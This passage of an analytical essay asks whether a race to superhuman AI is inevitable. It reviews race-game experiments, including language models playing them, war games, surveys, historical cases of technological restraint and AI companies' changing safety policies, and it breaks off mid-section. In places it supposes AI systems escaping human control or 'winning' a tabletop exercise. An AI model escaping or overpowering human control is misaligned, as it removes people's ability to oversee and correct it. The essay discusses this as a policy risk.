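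The rival's behavior predicted unsafe play much better. A player whose rival had just been unsafe had nearly twice the odds of being unsafe in the next round. Players who fell behind also tended to play less safely, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of being ahead or behind is barely significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

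The game's rules may explain why the level of danger mattered so little. If both players are safe in all nine rounds, each earns 9 points along the way and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them is unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe round brings only a 10% chance of losing everything, so that player can expect about 99 points. A small lapse is therefore very profitable in this game, but in a real race it would be so only if a slight lead won nearly everything.

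A setback in the experiment also harmed only the winner, who lost everything. That reasonably represents companies rushing out a faulty product, but it omits the main reason for restraint in the earlier models, that one side's mistake could ruin both. The experiment is evidence that people copy a rival's carelessness, but much weaker evidence that they would do so if they expected it to kill them.

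### Language models in the same games

People increasingly use AI agents to negotiate and allocate resources, and researchers have begun to test how such agents behave in these games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-company race. Over the first five rounds, human players had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

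The models were also much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of moves among the players. Humans used all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 used only two. A change in the prompt's wording could matter more than a player's position in the race. In races of three to five companies, when GPT-5-nano was leading, it was unsafe 6% of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63% if it described a bold one.

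A model may also make a legal move without keeping track of the game. When the researchers questioned one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the race, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of play only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but experimenters who want to use a model's choices as a forecast should first check that it can work out who is winning.

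Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave Milinski's game to five models. Four contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, but four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and the money achieved nothing. When asked separately which strategy paid more, three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, yet they kept contributing almost the same amount. The models' restraint was closer to a default than to a response to danger, so it is weak evidence of what a frightened government would do.

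The mixed groups are more informative about agreements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always pays exactly its fair share, and groups made up only of that model reached the target every time. Qwen3-235B tends to pay its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When it took one of the six seats in such a group, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which pays slightly more than its share, could absorb the shortfall. An agreement that requires only just enough from each party can fail if one of them lapses at the end. With superhuman AI, a safety margin would have to come from stopping well short of the danger, since the other parties can't make up for one that defects.

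Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens if models that earn more replace those that earn less. Within any group, whoever contributes less earns more on average, unless disaster is certain and everyone loses everything. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the models had been picked at random. In a population of thirty, with groups formed at random, selection favoured the fair-sharing model at moderate and high risk. Hendrycks's argument that selection rewards carelessness therefore depends partly on how many competitors there are. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is closer to the single group.

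### War games

In a war game, people play governments and companies working through an imagined crisis. Players of Intelligence Rising represent states such as the United States and China, or developers such as Alphabet and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

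The facilitators' account covers 43 games, but they did not compare groups that differed in only one respect, as an experiment would. Their account is useful for finding out what can go wrong with an agreement, but much less useful for estimating how often real states would sign one. The games also simulate a race from the outset, so they are a poor test of whether states would start one. Players still reached agreements, which is evidence against the idea that nobody in a race can imagine an alternative, though players who trusted the wrong rival risked only losing a game.

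In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants act as senior members of the US National Security Council facing a crisis caused by advanced AI. With a facilitator playing the national security adviser, they discuss options from their staff and recommend a response to the president. RAND has reported on four runs of one scenario. Because the participants represent only the American government, the exercises can show how American officials might argue for or against holding back, but not whether China would hold back too.

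Two runs of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, show how much the assigned roles matter. In one, the American administration was far more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had those qualities and everyone else behaved roughly as expected. China had much less leverage than the United States had in the first run, and the AI systems won easily. Two runs are too few to establish that American leadership is necessary. Nor can an exercise show whether states would hold back if how worried each state is has been set in advance.

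### Expert estimates and public opinion

In the models described earlier, restraint depends on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The median estimate for human extinction in such surveys is often about 5%. Respondents to an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

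These estimates are high for a technology that the respondents work on. Close to half the researchers would be at or above the 10% threshold from the LessWrong example. But the researchers don't decide whether to race, and the leaders who do may give lower estimates.

The surveys also asked about a different risk from the one in the models. Roussel and colleagues use them to justify the 15% risk in their model, which applies only if the winner races. A researcher's overall estimate covers both futures in which developers race and futures in which they are careful. Someone who says 15% may think the risk is 30% in a race and 5% otherwise, or 15% either way. A state that would win even if it slowed down has a reason to do so only if it holds the first of these beliefs.

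Public opinion in the United States leans towards restraint. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2023, YouGov found that 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and Reuters/Ipsos found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity.

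Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, treat the Reuters/Ipsos result as corroborating the 64%, but it doesn't really, because a person can think AI is dangerous and still want their own country to build it first. They also cite such polls as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, but these three polls used different questions, so they can't show an increase.

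It is also easy to agree that superintelligence should wait until it is safe when the question mentions no downside to waiting. The answers don't measure how many people would still want to wait if they expected China to go ahead, which is the choice a government in a race would face. The respondents were all American, and a moratorium would need support from China's leaders. The three results also don't measure how many people think superhuman AI is inevitable, which matters because someone who wants a halt but thinks it hopeless may never ask a politician for one.

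Even a large majority may get only a modest response from governments. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments acted after the warnings of 2023. The Biden administration required developers to share the results of safety tests, 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks, and several governments founded AI safety institutes. Governments evidently took the concern seriously, but none of these measures required a developer to stop.

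## Technologies that were held back, and technologies that were not

People who think superhuman AI is inevitable often rely on the premise that if a technology is possible and useful, somebody builds it. One useful technology that every capable country declined to build would refute that premise. But that example would be good evidence about superhuman AI only if the two cases were similar enough.

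### What makes a case comparable

It takes little restraint to give up something nobody much wants, so a past case is a better comparison if people strongly wanted the technology. The number of countries or companies able to do the work matters too, because any one of them might refuse to hold back. It also matters whether outsiders can see the work. Satellites can photograph a uranium plant, but not a freezer full of bacteria. Finally, a ban is easier to keep if inspectors can check it, which takes more than seeing the work. Inspectors could walk round a factory that grows bacteria in tanks without finding out whether it made vaccines or weapons.

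Superhuman AI would be enormously valuable to its owners if they could control it. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are anywhere near building it. Their data centres are hard to hide, but an outside observer can't tell whether one is training a dangerous model or a harmless one. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds no perfect match. Vermeer thinks that controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI if it is dangerous, needs substantial resources and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If it is dangerous but needs few resources, the governance of genetic engineering may be a better guide.

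### Technologies that nobody remembers

Anyone who counts cases from memory will probably overestimate how often people build what they can. Suppose ten useful technologies were possible and people built five. If historians remember all five, but only one of the five that people gave up, they will count six and conclude that people built 83%, when the true figure is 50%. Few people have heard, for example, of Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered scattering radioactive dust as a weapon, but dropped the idea even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

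Lists of abandoned technologies can exaggerate how often people give up something valuable, because they include things that were never much good. The nuclear-powered aeroplane was expensive and dangerous, so giving it up took little restraint. A fairer test is how valuable a technology seemed at the time to the people who gave it up. This test is hard to apply, because officials who abandoned a project for political reasons may say afterwards that it would never have worked.

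### The race against a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany would be the first to make a bomb from it. The American scientists' fear peaked around mid-1942, just as their government was committing to a full-scale project. By the end of that year, according to the American Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built anything like the industrial plants of the Manhattan Project. The American project therefore spent most of its existence competing with a country that was no longer trying to build a bomb.

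The Americans found this out only in November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. The first American test was still eight months away. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left in December 1944 because his reason for joining no longer applied. No other scientist resigned for such a reason before the bomb was ready. Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

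Fear of a rival helped to start the project, but the work continued after the rival withdrew. By late 1944 the project had its own staff and factories, and its supporters had found other reasons to finish. This is good evidence that competition drives dangerous projects, even when the competition isn't real. It is also evidence against the view that ending an AI race would be enough to end the work.

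### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, recommended that an international authority own the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. The authority would rely more on doing the work itself than on inspecting what countries did. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added that violators would be punished swiftly and that no country could veto the punishment, and he announced the plan at the United Nations on 14 June 1946.

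Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union gave up its chance to build any. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

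The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes what followed as a debate in name only, in which neither side would change its position. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

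Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, shows that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But a few weeks earlier, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers had complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin had also begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

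The early nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union is probably the best historical example for people who think that rivals cannot agree to hold back. Both governments understood how destructive the bomb was, and both went on building it. But agreement was especially hard because the Soviet Union was a closed country that did not want to admit inspectors, and the United States already had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what writers on AI have learned from the period, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. An agreement made before anyone has superhuman AI would avoid some of that difficulty, but only if neither side was far ahead. The review also draws a more hopeful lesson, that a disruptive new technology can briefly make radical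 proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail.

Vermeer recounts that some American policymakers expected their nuclear monopoly to last indefinitely. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. The United States had won the race by four years but did not use that lead to stop its rival from catching up.

The bomb then spread much more slowly than most people expected. President Kennedy warned in the 1960s that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. Governments started or considered more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) attributes much of this success to the great powers, which offered protection to countries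 that complied and threatened those that didn't. It adds that keeping weapons from a tenth country is easier than keeping them from the first, because the tenth changes the balance of power much less.

Non-proliferation is therefore an example of countries holding back from a weapon that offered a large advantage, but the countries that enforced it kept their own nuclear weapons. A similar arrangement for AI could reduce the number of builders from twenty to two, which might make the technology safer without making superhuman AI any less certain.

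### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles by the early 1960s, and Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, intelligence analysts cut their estimate of its launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

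For the second time in twenty years, the United States had raced against a rival it greatly overestimated. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that thinks its rival is about to build a decisive weapon has the same reason to hurry whether or not it is right.

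Satellites that could count missile launchers eventually gave the United States and the Soviet Union a way to check an agreement, and in 1972 they signed the first limits on such missiles. By then each side could also retaliate after any attack, so additional warheads were worth little. Emery-Xu and colleagues say this is why the two countries could later agree to cut their deployed warheads in the START treaties. They don't know whether AI will ever reach a similar plateau. If each more capable system brings a further advantage, the incentive to race will not fade as it did with warheads.

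### A country that left a race

The United States once withdrew from a technological race while its rivals continued. President Kennedy launched a program to build a supersonic airliner in June 1963, when Britain and France were already developing Concorde and Pan Am had just taken options to buy it. The Soviet Union was working on the Tu-144. Both foreign aircraft had flown by March 1969, and supporters of the American one warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Congress still cut off the money in March 1971, after critics had attacked the airliner's cost, its sonic booms and the damage it might do to the upper atmosphere.

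Congress had little cause to regret cancelling the American supersonic airliner. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. The case shows that a great power does not have to match whatever its rivals build. However, the countries were competing for prestige and a doubtful market, and nobody expected the aircraft to give its owner a decisive military advantage. The American cancellation also did not prevent the technology from being built, since the British and French built one supersonic airliner and the Soviets built another.

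### Cloned and gene-edited people

Human cloning is a clearer case, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so many laboratories could probably attempt a human clone. Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, but there is no binding global ban. The UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005 by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, cites human cloning, along with biological and chemical weapons, as evidence that societies can draw red lines.

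This restraint has lasted almost thirty years, without inspectors, among countries that compete in nearly everything else. It refutes the premise that people always build what they can. It is a weaker precedent for superhuman AI, because a cloned child would take twenty years to grow up and would offer no obvious benefit to a government or a company.

The prohibition on heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that children pass on to their own descendants, has already failed once. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this, and scientists around the world condemned him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. By then a third child had been born from his experiments. The scandal did not set off a race to edit more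 embryos, but in 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be safe.

He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment affected three children, and governments could then punish him and restore the ban, so a ban on gene editing can survive an occasional violation. If a single superhuman AI could escape human control, a ban on building one would have to work every time, and none of the biological bans has had to meet that standard.

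### Pauses that scientists imposed on themselves

In July 1974 American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the hazards better. Laboratories complied, although Berg's group had no power to make them. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules. The American government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, when the harms people had feared did not appear.

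The pause had lasted about seven months. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, hurrying to clone the rat gene for insulin before its rivals, broke the rules by using a DNA carrier that the government had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. By 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria.

Asilomar is evidence that competing scientists can all stop for some months when they expect to resume, but it isn't evidence about a permanent halt, because nobody there attempted one. The pause also depended on a small profession whose members knew each other and didn't yet have much money at stake. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this kind of self-regulation is too weak for AI, because the rewards of risky work will outweigh the disapproval of colleagues.

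Biologists proposed a longer halt in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary living things. Immune systems might not recognise the bacteria and natural predators might not be able to digest them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that work. The group thought that making mirror bacteria would take at least another decade.

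Mirror life is in one respect the closest of these cases to superhuman AI, because it could harm the people who build it. But the scientists acted before there was an industry to oppose them, and chemists can get most of the hoped-for medical benefits from mirror molecules without creating a living cell. The halt is also only two years old, which is a short time to judge it by, since the work would take ten years.

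### A treaty with a secret programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Countries began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it set up no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, did much of the work. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

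Mistrust seems to have helped keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were also breaking the ban on such weapons, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991.

The United States held back and the Soviet Union didn't, so both sides of the argument can use this case. But the United States gave up little, because nuclear weapons already deterred any attacker. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of great powers limiting work on an important military technology unless something else could take its place. If nothing else could do what superhuman AI would do, a ban on it would have no clear precedent. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage by breaching the treaty, so the treaty could survive. A government that suspected a rival of secretly building superhuman AI could not assume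 that the rival would gain no such advantage.

### How far the examples carry over

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues from cases like these that restraint is ordinary. Her list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Small obstacles can also hold up things that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought",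 and that people who write about AI too easily treat any pressure as irresistible.

She also argues that restraint doesn't always require a treaty. People everywhere refrain from eating sand because they know it would do them no good. If superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, it would be worthless to its builders, and understanding this would be enough to stop them. She points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though they have no explicit agreement not to and she thinks either would make them more competitive.

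Much of this evidence concerns delay. Doctors eventually got penicillin, and strep A trials resumed. Such delays support Grace's argument that people could slow AI down, but they are much weaker evidence that people could hold it back for good. Her comparison with sand also holds only if everyone able to build superhuman AI agrees that it would be ruinous, and at present they don't.

The main reply to her is that none of these technologies offered a comparable economic gain. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, who also co-wrote the Mechanize essay, estimates that AI able to replace human labour could raise output by several orders of magnitude. It points out that there are few precedents for regulating anything that could raise output even tenfold. The closest is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of the machines and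 the emigration of workers who understood them, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. By the 1840s the government saw that the bans were futile and repealed them.

England, however, was trying to keep to itself a technology that was visibly making it rich. That makes the case a relevant and discouraging precedent for export controls, but it has little bearing on an agreement under which nobody has the technology, because there would be no working machines to smuggle and no country getting rich from them for others to imitate. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they don't rule it out. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation, and they accept that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into doing more.

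The size of the payoff is also less certain than the reply assumes. Steam engines made their owners richer even though some exploded, but superhuman AI would enrich its owner only if the owner could control it.

### Why restraint gets harder with time

People may find a technology hard to give up even after they come to regret it. Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) describes how this happened with the atomic bomb. When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, but Truman was only half persuaded that it threatened humanity's survival, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their alliances and defence plans around the weapon. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control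 before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer, but they would make one far worse if it happened. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president who serves for eight years faces a risk of about 8%, and can reasonably hope to leave office before one happens. Over a century the risk is about 63%. Each generation can therefore find the gamble attractive and leave most of the danger to its successors. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall's summary of his argument, applies it to AI with an image from Yudkowsky and Soares, two writers who want AI development stopped. In the image, companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the ladder explodes when somebody reaches the top. Nobody knows where the top is, so climbing one more rung always looks like a good bet.

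Rendall's account explains why people keep a dangerous technology once it exists, but only partly explains why they build it. Lock-in may begin earlier for superhuman AI, because companies sell every step towards it. Unlike a partly built atomic bomb, which earns nobody money, the AI systems developed along the way already support a large industry, whose customers and investors would lose from a halt. The political scientist Florian Rabitz finds a similar problem in international regulation generally. When a technology is new, uncertainty and unequal capabilities keep governments from cooperating. These obstacles shrink with time, but by then the technology is locked in.

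Arms control is also difficult for AI because forbidden systems are hard to tell from permitted ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Nuclear weapons depend on distinctive plants with few other uses, but military and civilian AI are often the same thing. Inspectors could therefore verify an AI treaty only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets, which few governments would allow. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join so that they could sell to governments and avoid losing access to valuable markets.

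The cartel might calm an arms race, but it would not stop anyone from building superhuman AI, because a company could do so with hardware that everyone agreed was civilian. A ban would have to forbid some civilian work too. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would do this by prohibiting activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody knows at which point further progress would produce it.

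### The cases compared

| Case | Prize | Able to do it | Work visible to outsiders | Ban easy to check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery, 1780s–1840s | Very large | Several countries | Partly | No | Spread despite England's bans |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–1949 | Very large | A few countries | Hardly | Not without inspectors in the Soviet Union | Both rivals built it |
| Nuclear weapons in other countries | Large | Dozens | Mostly | Yes, with inspectors | Most held back |
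| Long-range missiles | Large | Two at first | Once satellites could see them | Yes, from then on | A race, then limits |
| Supersonic airliner | Modest | Three teams | Yes | Yes | One stopped, two went on |
| Human cloning | Small | Many laboratories | No | Partly | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Many laboratories | No | Partly | Held back, with a breach in 2018 |
| Combining DNA, 1974–1975 | Large | Many laboratories | No | No | Stopped for months, then resumed |
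| Mirror bacteria | Small | None yet | Hardly | Partly | Held back since 2024 |
| Biological weapons | Modest for nuclear powers | Many countries | No | No | One superpower stopped, the other cheated |
| Superhuman AI | Enormous if controllable | None yet, a few close | Large data centres, yes | Disputed | Undecided |

Cloning alone refutes the premise that people build every useful technology they can. But the table contains no case in which several rivals could reach a very large prize and all of them held back for good, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim that rivals always build when the prize is large enough. That claim is based on very few examples, chiefly the atomic bomb, and in those the builders had good reason to think they could control what they made.

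## What AI companies have done under competition

The leading AI companies have competed for about a decade, and several of them wrote down in advance what they would do if the competition became dangerous. Their conduct is better evidence than any simulated race, but it is hard to interpret because nobody can observe what they would have done without rivals. A company might have weakened a safety rule even without competition, or paused to protect its reputation. The most informative cases are promises that mention rivals, changes that a company itself blamed on competition, and delays that left the company worse off in some way.

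### Founders who wanted to be the careful ones

OpenAI and Anthropic both began partly because their founders feared that someone else would build AGI less carefully. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

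Each new laboratory added another rival, which usually makes a race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The founders hoped that a careful company would also change how the others behaved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

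There is some evidence that AI companies copy their rivals' safety practices. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors a month later. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top on safety. So far the rivals have copied practices that don't slow them down much, which is weak evidence that they would copy a long pause.

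### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared a late-stage race to AGI without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

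If every lab had made and believed such a promise, the leader could have slowed down near the end without fear of being overtaken. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival deserved its help and how close the rival was, and a company that wants to continue can usually find a reason to doubt one or the other. OpenAI has never publicly used the clause, although its own former staff founded one of its main rivals for the sake of safety.

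The charter clause came closest to being tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had complained about his candour, not the charter, so the episode is not direct evidence about the clause. But it suggests that a board trying to enforce such a promise could lose its staff to a competitor, which is the displacement mechanism in the argument for inevitability.

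Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* still cited the clause as a way to avoid racing, alongside a cap on what its shareholders could earn. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured as a for-profit business in 2025. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that it also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. In April 2026 it issued new principles that leave out the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company seems to have stopped repeating the promise without formally withdrawing it.

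Competition is one explanation for the change of course, and the timing fits. Altman gave a different reason. Euronews quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Helping one project finish first would do the opposite. This is a serious objection to the clause, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its products.

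### Google after ChatGPT

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a capable chatbot model, in May 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because such models made things up and said offensive things. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in January it described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google opened Bard to users on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

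Google changed its stated tolerance for risk soon after ChatGPT's release, which is about as clear a case of competitive pressure as observational evidence can provide. But Google's earlier caution had commercial motives too. A chatbot's wrong answers could damage the reputation of Google's search engine, and its good answers could take away the clicks that advertisers pay for. ChatGPT gave Google a commercial reason to drop that caution, so the reversal is weaker evidence about how a company would act if it feared a catastrophe.

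OpenAI was also aware that a release could speed up its rivals. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked forecasters how the launch would affect the race among AI developers. They thought waiting another six months would make the launch accelerate the race less. OpenAI had already spent more than six months testing the model and released it without the additional delay.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

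Some companies have since added provisions about competitors to their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

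OpenAI's reasoning resembles RAND's assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If anyone can already use a rival's model to make a weapon, OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent little. This argument holds for some kinds of misuse but is much weaker for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled AI is a second chance for something to go wrong. The clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others. OpenAI's conditions limit how far the standard can fall, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

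Anthropic's retreat is better documented. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. In it, the company committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its progress outran its ability to comply, regardless of what others did.

Anthropic revised the policy several times before giving up that promise. In October 2024 it gave itself more flexibility in how it tested its models and extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025 it decided that its stricter security standard, ASL-3, did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one. This is plausible, but Anthropic made the change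 eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, abandoned the unconditional promise. The company attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that a company statement cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

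What remains is a set of conditional promises:

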